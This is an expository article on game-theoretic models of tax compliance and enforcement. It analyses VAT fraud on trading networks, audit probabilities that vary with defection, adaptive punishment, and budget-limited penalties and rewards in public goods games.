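Chica and colleagues found that the starting share of cooperators made no difference to the final state when they tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.6, although it should matter in a stag hunt. The model's 1% rate of random switching may explain this, because it has a strong effect when payoff differences are this small. In a well-mixed population playing the average game, random switching removes one of the two stable states unless the tipping point is between about 35% and 65% cooperators, which corresponds to α between about 0.25 and 0.28. Tests at 0.1, 0.2,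 0.3 and so on would miss that range.

### Trading networks

Real firms trade with particular partners, so Chica and colleagues also placed 10,000 firms on a network modelled on the Canary Islands data, in which most firms have very few partners and some have a great many. On this network, cooperation declined gradually as the evaded share rose, and it survived at shares well above the one at which cooperation collapsed in the well-mixed population.

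The average firm in this network has about two partners, so most firms never have a large transaction. A firm with two partners has a 96% chance that both of its deals are small. If it compares itself with similar firms, the relevant game is the one for small transactions, where cooperation dominates up to α = 0.4 and can survive up to 0.6.

Large transactions still create defectors. At α = 0.3, a firm that cheats on a large deal expects about 34 from it, while an honest firm gets at most 1. Averaged with a small deal, the cheating firm's payoff is still about 17, so a partner that compares payoffs with it will almost always copy it. But the copier usually has only small deals, where cheating earns 0.25, so it has a strong incentive to switch back when it next compares itself with an honest firm. Defection should therefore persist in patches around the large transactions, which number about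 200 and involve at most 4% of the firms in the network.

Denser networks spread this influence further. With nine partners, about one firm in six has at least one large transaction. Chica and colleagues compared networks with average numbers of partners from about two to nine. Sparse networks kept more cooperation when the evaded share was high, while dense ones came closer to full cooperation when it was low, which the researchers attribute to faster spread. They also found that cooperation benefited when well-connected firms traded mainly with each other if little was at stake, and mainly with poorly connected firms if evasion was more tempting.

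Other work on networks also suggests that unequal games can help cooperators. In *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations*, Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016) mixed prisoner's dilemmas with snowdrift games on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks. When the two games had similar payoffs, the population behaved as if it were playing their average. When the games differed more, cooperation was often higher than in the average game, by almost 30 percentage points in some random networks. The comparison with tax fraud is loose, because they redrew the game for each interaction, whereas a transaction in the tax model keeps its size. But the gap between small and large transactions is far wider than any difference between games that they tried.

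The fitted network, in which the average firm has about two partners, may be too sparse. If every recorded operation linked a different pair of firms, the average would be about 12. An average of two fits the records only if each pair of trading firms appears about six times. The fit also describes only firms with at least 88 partners, so it gives little information about ordinary firms. Since sparse networks keep more cooperation when evaded shares are high, the simulations may overstate how well honesty survives at those shares.

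### Fines, rewards and inspection costs

Chica and colleagues varied K, the cost of being inspected, from 0 to 2 on the network. Raising K increased cooperation when the evaded share was between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. Outside that range it made almost no difference, because firms were already nearly all honest or nearly all dishonest. This fits the payoffs, since K affects the outcome only in a stag hunt. They conclude that an authority gains most from K when the population contains both cooperators and defectors.

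Fines and rewards have a larger effect because they change both differences. The next table applies the formulas above to the average game, changing one standard value at a time, with the evaded shares in brackets.

| Change | Cooperation dominant up to e = | Bistable up to e = |
|---|---|---|
| Standard values | 4 (0.21) | 6 (0.32) |
| K from 1 to 2 | 4 (0.21) | 8 (0.42) |
| s from 1 to 2 | 8 (0.42) | 10 (0.53) |
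| f from 1.5 to 1 | 2 (0.11) | 3 (0.16) |
| f from 1.5 to 1.75 | 8 (0.42) | 12 (0.63) |
| f from 1.5 to 2 | no limit | – |
| a from 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 (0.53) | 16 (0.84) |

Raising the fine multiplier by a sixth does at least as much as doubling the reward. At f = 2 the expected payment equals the evaded sum, so cheating has no expected gain, however large the transaction. The reward is a fixed amount, so the gain from cheating on any large enough transaction exceeds it.

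On the network, Chica and colleagues raised rewards from 1 to 2 and varied the fine multiplier, f, from 1 to 2. At f = 1, a caught defector only repays the tax. When firms expected the same audit probability for all transactions, high fines promoted cooperation best. The ranking changed when firms expected large transactions to be much more likely to be audited than small ones, which is a form of enforcement that varies with the amount evaded.

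Chica and colleagues also cite an earlier bargaining model by Silvia Fedeli and Francesco Forte, who recommended raising the chance of inspection over raising penalties. The tax game gives this slight support. Increasing a or f by 10% has the same effect on the expected fine, but a higher a also increases aK. The stag hunt then runs from 5.7 to 8.9 with a = 0.55, and from 5.7 to 8.6 with f = 1.65. This comparison leaves out what the extra audits cost the authority, and Chica and colleagues list the missing costs of rewards and penalties among their study's limitations.

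### Firms that disagree about the odds

In the standard version, all firms share one belief about the audit probability. Chica and colleagues instead drew each firm's belief from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of up to 0.4. Disagreement increased cooperation when the evaded share was high but not when it was low. In both cases it moved the population toward an even split.

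Beliefs in the tails of the distribution can explain both effects. A firm that puts the chance of an audit above two thirds expects to lose by evading any sum. About 20% of firms put it that high when the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 34% do when it is 0.4. These firms have a reason to be honest even when all the others are tempted to evade. When the evaded share is 0.1, cooperation dominates if every firm puts the chance of an audit at 50%, but a firm in the lower tail that puts it below about 31% expects to gain by cheating whenever its partner cheats too.

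So an authority that makes firms' beliefs more uniform, for instance by publishing its audit rate, might reduce compliance where evasion is tempting and increase it elsewhere. This assumes the mean belief stays at 0.5, but publishing a true rate well below what firms had imagined would also lower the mean.

### Limits of the calibration

The data are from 2002, and the study does not show whether firms' trading patterns or the authority's ability to match reports have changed since. The records also do not distinguish fraud from error, since a mismatch can arise when a seller and a buyer book the same sale in different years or make a typing mistake.

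The mismatches also cannot separate the share of firms that cheat from the amount each one evades. The simulations give every defector the same α. In the data, a mismatch near zero could come from two nearly honest firms or from two firms that misreport by similar amounts in the same direction. The realistic range of 0 to 0.5 therefore describes discrepancies and may not be a good guide to how much a typical evader hides.

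The shared belief about audits is another strong simplification, even with the random variation described above, because beliefs do not change with experience. A firm does not become more careful after an audit, and its neighbours do not hear about it. Enforcement is also fixed, unlike in two later models. In *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño, 2026), the chance of detection falls when fewer people pay, because tax revenue funds enforcement. In *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), the inspectors are on their own network, and some take bribes.

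Every defector also pays the same multiple, f, of the evaded sum, although real penalties often depend on intent. If f were 2 for large transactions and stayed at 1.5 for small ones, cheating on a large deal would no longer bring any expected gain. In the average game, cooperation would then dominate up to an evaded share of 0.41 instead of 0.21, even though only one transaction in fifty would carry the higher fine.

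The two firms in the model choose separately. If a buyer and a seller agreed to understate a sale by the same amount, their reports would match and trigger no audit, and Chica and colleagues removed matching reports from their data. The pair gains nothing from this alone, because the seller saves exactly the tax that the buyer can no longer deduct. They do gain if the buyer also hides the resale to its customers, who do not file declarations. *VAT Compliance Incentives* (2020) models such agreements by treating buyer and seller as a coalition that plays against the tax authority, and calculates how often the authority must audit to make the coalition comply.

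## Enforcement that rises or falls with the amount of defection

In the schemes described so far, a defector faces the same chance of punishment whether one person in a hundred cheats or everybody does. Real enforcement rarely stays that constant. Courts back up when crime is common, and governments hire more inspectors after a scandal. Let a(x) be the audit probability when the share of cooperators is x. The defector's advantage becomes

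g − a(x)F

and its sign can now change as the population changes.

As before, the two ends of the range decide the outcome. At x = 1 a lone defector lives among cooperators and faces the probability a(1). At x = 0 everyone defects and each defector faces a(0). Each value is either above or below the threshold g/F:

- If a(1) is above g/F and a(0) is below it, the population is bistable. Enforcement deters the first cheat but fails once cheating is general. This requires decreasing enforcement, meaning that the chance of an audit falls as defection grows.
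- If a(1) is below g/F and a(0) is above it, cooperators and defectors coexist. A few cheats get away with it, but further cheating brings more inspections. This requires increasing enforcement.
- If both are above g/F, cooperation takes over, and if both are below it, defection does, just as with a constant probability.

When a(x) is a straight line, the two strategies do equally well at

x\* = [a(0) − g/F] / [a(0) − a(1)]

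In the irrigation example, with a gain of 1 and a fine of 5, the threshold is 20%. The table compares six schemes. Averaged over all values of x, the first three inspect 25% of defectors and the last three inspect 15%.

| Chance for a lone defector, a(1) | Chance when all defect, a(0) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | Cooperation takes over |
| 40% | 10% | Bistable, tipping point at 33% cooperators |
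| 10% | 40% | Coexistence at 67% cooperators |
| 15% | 15% | Defection takes over |
| 25% | 5% | Bistable, tipping point at 75% cooperators |
| 5% | 25% | Coexistence at 25% cooperators |

If average enforcement stays the same, changing how steeply it varies with defection leaves the defector's advantage at x = 1/2 unchanged, but raises it on one side of that point and lowers it on the other. When the average is already high enough to deter cheating, a slope brings no benefit and can do harm, because enforcement may drop below the threshold at one end. When the average is too low, a slope in either direction helps. Enforcement that falls as defection rises can protect cooperation where it is already common, while enforcement that rises with defection can keep some cooperators in a population that would otherwise have none.

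### Where the gain is largest

These results assume that g is the same at every x. If the gain from defecting also varies, the best slope depends on the game. In the snowdrift game of the first section, a lone defector gains 1, but a defector among defectors does worse than a cooperator, so the authority needs to deter only the lone defector. With a fine of 5, cooperation takes over if the chance of inspection is 25% when cheating is rare and falls to zero when everyone cheats. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by being the first to defect, but a lone cooperator among defectors loses 2. The authority could therefore ignore isolated cheats, provided that the chance of inspection rises above 40% when everyone cheats. A constant scheme would have to inspect more than 20% of defectors in the snowdrift game, and more than 40% in the stag hunt, at every x.

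### History and hysteresis

Enforcement that weakens as defection spreads also makes cooperation harder to restore than to keep. Suppose the chance of inspection for a lone defector is A, and it falls to A/4 when everyone defects. With the threshold at 20%, a population of defectors begins to cooperate only when A exceeds 80%. Once everyone cooperates, cooperation lasts as long as A stays above 20%. Between those values, two populations with identical enforcement can behave differently, one cooperating and the other defecting, because of their histories. Physicists call this hysteresis, and *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (2012) reports it in a game where players contribute to a common pool and can also punish one another.

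When the audit probability rises with the share of defectors, the level of cooperation does not depend on past enforcement. If the probability is A when everyone defects and A/4 for a lone defector, cooperators appear when A passes 20%, make up two thirds of the population at 40%, and take over at 80%. If the authority then lowers A, cooperation falls back through the same levels.

### When enforcement rises and then falls

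The audit probability can rise and then fall as defection increases. For example, three farmers might share a channel that each is supposed to help weed. If one farmer leaves the weeds, the water slows too little for anyone to complain, and the chance of inspection is 10%. If two leave them, the third complains, and the chance rises to 40%. If all three do, nobody is left to complain, and the chance falls back to 10%.

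Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, worked out what can happen in groups like this when they form at random from a large population. They list what a player would gain by switching to cooperation when none of the others cooperate, when one does, and so on. The sign of the first gain determines whether full defection is stable, and the sign of the last determines whether full cooperation is stable. The number of mixtures at which both strategies have equal payoffs is either the number of times the sign changes along the list or lower than that by an even number.

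For the three farmers, with a gain of 1 and a fine of 5, the list is −0.5, +1, −0.5. It has two sign changes, so there are either two such mixtures or none (or one, if the two merge). Solving the quadratic gives 21% and 79% cooperators. Defection takes over if the share of cooperators starts below 21%, and the population settles at 79% if it starts above that. A purely increasing or purely decreasing scheme cannot produce both a tipping point and a stable mixture.

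The signs alone do not guarantee it, however, because the chance of inspection after a complaint also has to exceed 30%. If a complaint raised the chance to only 25%, it would still be above the 20% threshold, but the groups in which it applied would be too few to outweigh the others, and defection would take over from any starting point.

### Why the chance of punishment can move either way

Economists of crime usually study how the expected sanction affects the crime rate. In *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions*, Bar-Gill and Harel (2001) instead studied how the crime rate affects the expected sanction. They concluded that a higher crime rate can raise or lower the expected sanction, by varying amounts, and built a model of deterrence that includes this effect.

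The chance that a defector is investigated can fall as defection rises, because an agency with limited staff can investigate only so many cases. This is how more cheating can lead to still more cheating in *Tax Riots* (Bassetto and Phelan, 2006) and *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game* (Baker and Miceli, 2024). An authority that looks for tax returns out of line with those of similar firms will also find fewer suspicious returns if all of those firms cheat.

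When cooperators do the punishing, enforcement tends to fall as defection rises, because fewer players are left to punish. Suppose a defector loses 5 with probability 1/2 whenever it meets a cooperator, and nothing when it meets another defector. Its chance of being punished is then a(x) = x/2, where x is the share of cooperators. If defecting gains 1, the tipping point is 40% cooperators, and it rises to 50% if punishing also costs the cooperator 1 each time. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a game where players contribute to a common pool. When punishment is strong enough, cooperation succeeds only if its starting share is above a tipping point, which rises with the cost of punishing.

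Enforcement can also rise with defection, because widespread cheating attracts complaints, press coverage and political demands for action, and one caught defector may lead investigators to others. Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, take this to be the usual pattern in real institutions, where enforcement intensifies as defection spreads and relaxes as cooperation returns. Both effects can occur together. A tax authority might audit a smaller share of evaders during a few years of rising fraud, then receive more money.

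### Two audit probabilities in the tax game

In the VAT fraud model of Chica and colleagues, the audit probability can be a linear function of the gap between the seller's and the buyer's reports. The probability is a1 when one firm cheats and the gap is e, and a2 when both cheat and the gap is 2e. Enforcement is increasing if a2 is higher than a1 and decreasing if a1 is higher. In a well-mixed population, a defector expects an audit with probability a(x) = xa1 + (1 − x)a2, so the probability is a(1) = a1 for a lone defector and a(0) = a2 when everyone defects.

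With unequal probabilities, the two differences are

T − R = e(1 − a1f) − a1K − s

P − S = e(1 − a2f) − s − (a2 − a1)K

As before, f is the multiple of the evaded sum that an audited cheat pays, K is the cost of being inspected and s is the value of an honest reputation. K cancels out of P − S when a1 and a2 are equal but not when they differ, because a firm with a dishonest partner changes its chance of an audit from a1 to a2 by cheating too. K therefore discourages the firm from cheating if a2 is higher than a1 and encourages it to cheat if a2 is lower.

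Take an evaded sum of 5, f = 1.5, K = s = 1, and a2 = 0.5. Changing only a1 gives three different games:

| a1 | R | S | T | P | T − R | P − S | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (increasing) | 1 | 0.7 | 2.45 | 0.75 | +1.45 | +0.05 | Defection takes over |
| 0.5 (constant) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | Bistable, tipping point at 50% |
| 0.7 (decreasing) | 1 | 0.3 | −0.95 | 0.75 | −1.95 | +0.45 | Bistable, tipping point at 19% |

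The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, which a constant audit probability cannot produce in this model. The middle row is the stag hunt from the previous section. The bottom row is a coordination game in which a lone cheat loses heavily. This agrees with Chica and colleagues' map of the possible games for a fixed a2. They found that decreasing enforcement mostly led to harmony and coordination games, while increasing enforcement left a large region of prisoner's dilemmas and snowdrift games, where they expect defection.

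The formulas also show what happens for other evaded sums:

| a1 (with a2 = 0.5) | Cooperation takes over | Coexistence | Bistable | Defection takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | e below 2.4 | 2.4 to 4.8 | never | above 4.8 |
| 0.5 | e below 4 | never | 4 to 6 | above 6 |
| 0.7 | e below 3.2 | never | above 3.2 | never |

At a1 = 0.7 an honest population resists cheating however large the sum, because a1f is above 1 and a lone cheat loses money on average. But the tipping point rises with the sum, from 19% at e = 5 to 61% at e = 20, and the range in which cooperation wins from any start is smaller than under constant enforcement. Raising a1 makes even an honest firm more likely to be audited if its partner is dishonest, so the first honest firms are less able to survive among cheats.

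### The same amount of auditing

The comparison above favours decreasing enforcement partly because that case includes more auditing. With a2 fixed at 0.5, moving a1 from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the slope but also raises the average of the two probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. A fairer test would change only the slope. Chica and colleagues did not make this comparison, but the next table shows it, calculated from their payoffs and again using an evaded sum of 5.

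| a1 | a2 | T − R | P − S | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | +1.45 | −1.65 | Coexistence at 53% cooperators |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | Bistable, tipping point at 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −1.95 | +2.15 | Bistable, tipping point at 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.25 | +1.95 | Bistable, tipping point at 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.25 | −1.45 | Cooperation takes over |

In the first three rows the average is 0.5, and the advantage of decreasing enforcement disappears. Increasing enforcement (0.3 and 0.7) makes the game a snowdrift game, and just over half of firms end up honest whatever the starting mixture. Under decreasing enforcement (0.7 and 0.3), all firms end up honest if at least 52% start honest, and none do otherwise. If every starting share were equally likely, decreasing enforcement would produce 48% honest firms on average, and increasing enforcement 53%.

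The last two rows fix a1 at 0.5 and vary a2, and this time the increasing scheme makes cooperation take over. So the ranking depends on which probability stays fixed. The slope alone gives neither scheme an advantage, and whichever scheme adds audits looks better.

The slope determines what kind of failure an authority risks. Under the decreasing scheme with 0.7 and 0.3, a population of cheats is stable, and each firm in it earns 2.45, compared with 1 in an honest population. Firms would then have no collective interest in returning to honesty, although the treasury would lose tax on every sale. Under the increasing scheme, about half of firms always cheat, and about 30% of transactions lead to an audit for as long as this mixture lasts. The decreasing scheme needs no audits once everyone is honest, because honest reports always match.

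The lowest audit probabilities that make cooperation win from any start increase slightly with the amount of defection. For an evaded sum of 5, a1 must exceed 0.47 and a2 must exceed about 0.53. The pair 0.48 and 0.53 is enough, although its average is barely above 0.5. A constant probability of 0.5 leaves the population bistable, and a constant probability would have to exceed 0.533 for cooperation to win from any start. The increasing scheme needs slightly less auditing because of K, since a lower a1 spares honest firms some of the audits that their partners' cheating causes.

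### Cheats who find one another

All of these figures assume that firms meet at random. Real firms choose their partners, and under decreasing enforcement a cheat has a good reason to choose another cheat. The difference between a cheat's payoff with an honest partner and with a dishonest one is

T − P = (a2 − a1)(ef + K)

T is higher than P only if a2 is higher than a1. Chica and colleagues describe T as higher than P in general, but the order reverses when enforcement decreases with defection. With a1 = 0.7 and a2 = 0.3, a cheat loses 0.95 with an honest partner (T) and gains 2.45 with a dishonest one (P).

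Suppose a firm is certain to meet its own type 20% of the time and meets a random firm otherwise. Under the decreasing scheme, the tipping point rises from 52% to 61% cooperators, so cooperation becomes harder to reach. Under the increasing scheme, the stable share of cooperators rises from 53% to 69%, because cheats who meet each other attract more audits. Decreasing enforcement is therefore weakest against organised fraud, in which firms cheat together on purpose.

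### Auditing small or large transactions

When transactions differ in size, the audit function also determines which sizes the authority watches most closely. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, firms cooperated more when they expected audits mainly on small transactions than when they expected them mainly on large ones. This was because 98% of the links in the network were small, and the difference vanished when small and large transactions were made equally common.

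Here too, the better policy involves more auditing. Suppose the chance of an audit when both firms cheat is 0.8 on small transactions and 0.2 on large ones. If every firm cheated, the authority would audit 79% of transactions. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would audit 21%. The average game of the previous section, in which each deal has the average payoffs of small and large ones, gives an idea of how much the extra auditing matters. If each defector evades 30% of the tax due, this game is bistable under the policy aimed at small deals, with a tipping point at 16% cooperators. Under the policy aimed at large deals, defection takes over because T − R is 1.6 and P − S is 0.5.

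Each audit still does more to reduce the incentive to cheat when the authority aims it at a large deal. Spreading the same 21% evenly over all transactions would leave T − R at 2.7 and P − S at 2.9. Auditing small deals is better only because the authority audits so many more of them.

The simulations also say little about the slope. The audit function is a single straight line through the values for two cheats on a small deal and two cheats on a large one, and the amounts at stake in these two cases are far apart. Within a small transaction the line is almost flat. With 0.8 for small deals and 0.2 for large ones, it gives these probabilities:

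| Transaction | One firm cheats (a1) | Both firms cheat (a2) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.807 | 0.8 |
| Large | 0.507 | 0.2 |

These figures do not depend on the share of tax that defectors evade. For 98% of transactions, enforcement is practically constant, and the policy changes its level but hardly its slope. The slope is steep only for large transactions. In the standard simulations, where both values are 0.5, the slope is zero for all transactions. The claim that decreasing enforcement favours cooperation therefore rests on the map of possible games, and the simulations barely test it.

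The straight line also weakens the policy aimed at large deals. A lone cheat on a large deal creates a gap about halfway along the line, so its chance of an audit is close to the average of the two values. That chance is 0.51 if the authority concentrates on small deals and 0.49 if it concentrates on large ones. Both are below the two thirds at which cheating stops being profitable, so the cheat expects a big profit either way. An authority that followed up every serious mismatch, however many firms caused it, would deter this cheat, but a straight line with these values cannot represent such a policy.

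The model also favours auditing small deals by assuming that each firm is either honest with all its partners or dishonest with all of them. A firm that stops cheating because of audits on small sales therefore stops cheating on large ones too. If firms could choose separately for each deal, they would be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones, which carry 48% of the tax due. The number of honest firms would then be a poor guide to the tax collected.

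### When enforcement takes time to respond

So far a(x) has responded immediately to any change in x. In practice an authority needs time to notice that fraud is rising and to hire and train inspectors. Ke and colleagues treat the strength of punishment as a second variable, b (β in their paper), with its own equation. This variable ranges from 0 (no punishment) to 1 (maximum punishment).

In their game, R = 1 and P = 0. Punishment takes a share b of the payoff T from a defector who meets a cooperator, and the cooperator receives a share η of what the defector loses. Apart from the renamed symbol, the payoffs become

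T with punishment = (1 − b)T

S with punishment = S + ηbT

Two defectors who meet each other go unpunished. The strength of punishment changes according to

db/dt = b(1 − b)[(1 − x) − θx]

so it rises when defectors outnumber θ times the cooperators, and falls when they do not. At the point where it stops changing, x = 1/(1 + θ). If both strategies survive at a steady level of punishment, the share of cooperators must be exactly this, whatever T, S and η are. With θ = 1, punishment relaxes as soon as more than half the population cooperates, and half is all the authority can hold.

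Whether the population actually settles there depends on η. Ke and colleagues start from a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2 and S = −0.6, and set θ = 1:

- At η = 0.2, full defection is stable even under maximum punishment. A lone cooperator receives so little compensation that it ends with −0.2, while two defectors get 0 each.
- At η = 0.4, cooperation and punishment rise and fall in turn without settling. Cheating spreads, punishment catches up, cooperation recovers, the authority relaxes, and cheating spreads again.
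- At η = 0.6, the cycles neither grow nor shrink, and their size depends on the starting point.
- At η = 0.8, the population settles at half cooperators, with b at 4/9. Punishment at that level has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game.

Punishment that responds immediately to defection produces a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, but a delay can turn that mixture into repeated waves of fraud and crackdown. An observer who sees only part of a cycle might conclude that a crackdown has failed, because defection is still rising as punishment gets tougher, or that it has permanently succeeded.

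In this model, an authority can demand more cooperation without punishing much more harshly. With η = 0.8, setting θ to 1/9 raises the stable share of cooperators from 50% to 90%, while b rises only from 0.44 to 0.49. However, the model leaves out the cost of punishing, and the fines fund the cooperators' compensation.

Ke and colleagues also let η be negative, so that punishment hurts cooperators as well, much as the inspection cost K hurts honest firms in the tax game. They start from a snowdrift game with T = 2 and S = 0.6, which would settle at 37.5% cooperators without punishment. At η = −0.2 and θ = 1, the population still settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors. At η = −0.4, it may settle at a mixture or end in full defection, depending on where it starts. At η = −0.8, defection takes over because the authority punishes more as defection rises, which hurts the remaining cooperators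 and leads to more defection.

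## Enforcement budgets that are spread thin

When an authority has a fixed amount to spend on punishment, each new defector leaves less money for punishing the others. The effect is easiest to calculate in a public goods game, the standard model of cooperation in groups.

Each of n players in such a game chooses whether to contribute c to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r > 1, and the players share it. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) uses a version that divides each contribution equally among the other group members, so nobody gets back any of their own money.

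Suppose five villagers can each put 1 into a fund for a well, and r = 3. If all of them pay, each receives 3, for a net gain of 2. A villager who keeps the money while the other four pay also receives 3, for a net gain of 3. Keeping the money saves exactly the contribution c whatever the others do, so defection dominates.

### One budget, many defectors

Suppose an institution has a budget of d per member, or nd for the group, and spends it on punishing defectors, divided equally among them. With n = 5 and d = 0.5, the budget is 2.5. A lone defector loses 2.5, two defectors lose 1.25 each, and five lose 0.5 each. Since keeping the money saves 1, defectors end up worse off if there are one or two of them, but better off if there are three or more.

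Groups form at random from a large population in which a share x cooperates. The institution spends its budget on every group that has at least one defector, which is a fraction 1 − xⁿ of groups. The average group has n(1 − x) defectors. Dividing the average spending by the average number of defectors gives an expected penalty of d(1 − xⁿ)/(1 − x), which is the same as d(1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹). So

cooperator's advantage = −c + d(1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ⁻¹)

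This is the defector's advantage with its sign reversed. The sum in brackets is close to n when nearly everyone cooperates and close to 1 when nearly everyone defects, so a defector's expected loss falls from about nd to about d as defection spreads. Defection therefore takes over if d is below c/n, and cooperation takes over if d is above c. Between those values the game is bistable. For the villagers, with d = 0.5, cooperation takes over only if more than about 52% of them cooperate at the start.

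The lower threshold falls as groups grow, because a larger group has a larger total budget to use against the first defector. In a group of 100, a budget of just over 0.01 per head is enough to keep full cooperation stable if c = 1. But this helps only a population that already cooperates. In large groups the tipping point is close to 1 − d/c, so with a budget of 0.05 per head, about 95% of the population must cooperate at the start for cooperation to spread.

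The calculation also assumes that the institution knows who defected and spends its whole budget on punishment. Finding one defector among 100 people may cost more than punishing that person.

### The same budget spent on rewards

Sasaki also considers an institution that divides its budget among the cooperators. With the villagers' numbers, a lone cooperator receives 2.5 for a contribution of 1, while five cooperators receive 0.5 each. The formula is the same as before with x replaced by 1 − x:

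cooperator's advantage = −c + d[1 + (1 − x) + … + (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹]

The thresholds are again c/n and c, but between them the population settles at a stable mixture. Cooperators do well while they are rare, and their reward shrinks as others join them. For n = 5 and c = 1:

| Budget per head (d) | Penalties: cooperation wins if it starts above | Rewards: population settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | never | no cooperators |
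| 0.25 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| more than 1 | any share | all cooperators |

Penalties work best when most people cooperate and rewards when few do, because in each case the institution has to punish or reward only a small number of people. Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, quote the sociologist Pamela Oliver on an arts fund that needs money from only 5% of the population. The fund can print the donors' names in a programme, but trying to punish the other 95% would be wasteful.

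### Reward first, then punish

Chen and colleagues asked how an institution should divide its budget between the two at each share of cooperators. In their public goods game, unlike the villagers', the whole group shares the pool, including the contributor. A contributor therefore gets back r/n of the contribution, and defecting saves c(1 − r/n). In their main example, with n = 5, r = 2 and c = 1, defecting saves 0.6.

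The defector's advantage is linear in the fraction of the budget that goes to rewards, so it is always best to spend the whole budget on either rewards or penalties. A gradual shift from rewards to penalties therefore does worse than a sudden one. If a unit of spending changes a player's payoff by the same amount whether it funds rewards or penalties, the institution should switch when cooperators reach 50% of the population. This point does not depend on the size of the budget or on r. If penalties are more effective per unit spent, the switch should come earlier, at about 38% with five players and penalties one and a half times as effective.

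In this example, rewards alone or penalties alone need a budget above 0.6 per head to guarantee full cooperation from any starting share of cooperators. The switching policy is weakest at its switching point, where the sum in brackets is 1.94, so it needs only 0.6/1.94, or about 0.31. With a smaller budget, cooperation can get stuck. At 0.25, rewards raise the share of cooperators to 38%, but penalties can raise it further only once it reaches 62%, so something else must bring it from 38% to 62%.

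Chen and colleagues also compared the cumulative cost of each policy. Rewards are expensive to maintain because the institution must keep paying everyone who cooperates. Restoring full cooperation after a single defector appeared cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with penalties or the switching policy. Penalties cost little once everyone cooperates, but converting a population of defectors with penalties alone cost about as much as with rewards. The switching policy cost the least when converting defectors and about as much as penalties when restoring cooperation.

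The switching policy's advantage also appeared in a simulation of 10,000 players on a square grid, where players interacted only with near neighbours and the institution responded to the share of cooperators in each neighbourhood. With a single cooperator at the start and a budget of 0.22 per head, rewards alone produced scattered islands of cooperators. Under the switching policy, the islands grew until no defectors were left, because the institution began to punish wherever cooperators had become the local majority. The result also held with smaller populations, other rules of imitation, and errors by the players or the institution. On the grid, responding to each neighbourhood worked better than responding to the average for the whole population.

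Chen and colleagues note that players in experiments who can choose between rewards and punishment often start with rewards and switch to punishment as contributions fall. In the model, the switch should come after contributions have risen. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the players are making a mistake or responding to something the model omits.

### The freedom to stay out

In the models so far, everyone has had to play. Sasaki adds a third option, staying out of the group and earning nothing. Anyone who joins pays an entrance fee to the institution, and the game takes place only if at least two people join. Sasaki reported the main result in 2012 with Åke Brännström, Ulf Dieckmann and Karl Sigmund, and the later paper works through every case.

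The option to leave turns the bistable game into one that ends in full cooperation. Take the villagers again, with a budget of 0.5 per head and a fee of 0.5, and start with everyone defecting:

1. Each defector pays the fee, loses 0.5 in penalties and receives nothing from the others, for a total of −1. Staying out pays 0, so people leave.
2. Once nearly everyone is out, a few people who join and all contribute earn 2 each, less the fee, or 1.5. This is more than the others earn by staying out, so cooperators spread.
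3. When everyone has joined and contributes, a lone defector receives 3 from the others but pays the fee of 0.5 and the whole punishment budget of 2.5, ending with 0. Cooperators earn 1.5, so the defector has no imitators.

Without penalties, the third step fails. The defector would keep 2.5 and spread, defection would drive people out again, and the population would cycle, with cooperation appearing only in short bursts. Penalties break the cycle when there is only one defector, because that is when punishment needs the smallest budget. The option to leave moves the population away from full defection, which a small budget cannot do. In the compulsory game, the institution would need more than 1 per head to do this, but with voluntary participation anything above c/n, or 0.2, is enough in the long run.

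The second step is the most fragile, because the first groups to form are small and the institution's budget grows with the number of participants. With a budget of 0.25 per head, a defector who meets one cooperator receives 3, pays the fee and loses 0.5 to punishment. This leaves 2, compared with 1.5 from cooperating. If defectors arrive this early, cooperation collapses and everybody leaves again. Sasaki's result therefore relies on small random changes of strategy. Eventually a few cooperators enter and fill the groups before any defector does, and in a full group of five the budget of 1.25 is enough to protect them.

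Staying out must also be better than being in a group of defectors and worse than being in a group of cooperators. The fee and the penalties ensure the first condition here, and the second requires (r − 1)c to exceed the fee. The institution must be able to exclude anyone who does not pay to join, and people who stay out must get nothing from the pool. These conditions may fit a club, a joint venture or a well with a locked gate, but they do not fit taxation, where leaving the system is usually the offence itself, or clean air, which people breathe whether or not they join.

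The option to leave helps much less when the budget is spent on rewards. At a budget of 0.25, rewards would keep 11% of the villagers cooperating in the compulsory game, but the average participant would lose about 0.17, so everyone would leave if they could. At budgets of about 0.28 or more, participants no longer lose money and a mixture of cooperators and defectors can survive, but full cooperation still requires a budget above 1.

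### Swamped enforcement

Research on crime derives the same bistable structure from the strain on limited staff mentioned in the previous section. *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* (Tabarrok, 1997) calculates how much this strain multiplies a rise in crime among rational, well-informed offenders. When one person commits more crime, the risk of punishment falls for everyone else, so they commit more too, which lowers the first person's risk again.

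In one version of the model, a change that by itself would lead one person to commit one extra crime ends up leading that person to commit nearly two. In a population of 100, the other 99 also commit about one extra crime each, so the total rises by 100. This case is extreme because Tabarrok chose a strength of response at the edge of the range in which stability is guaranteed. If people responded half as strongly, the total would rise by about 2.

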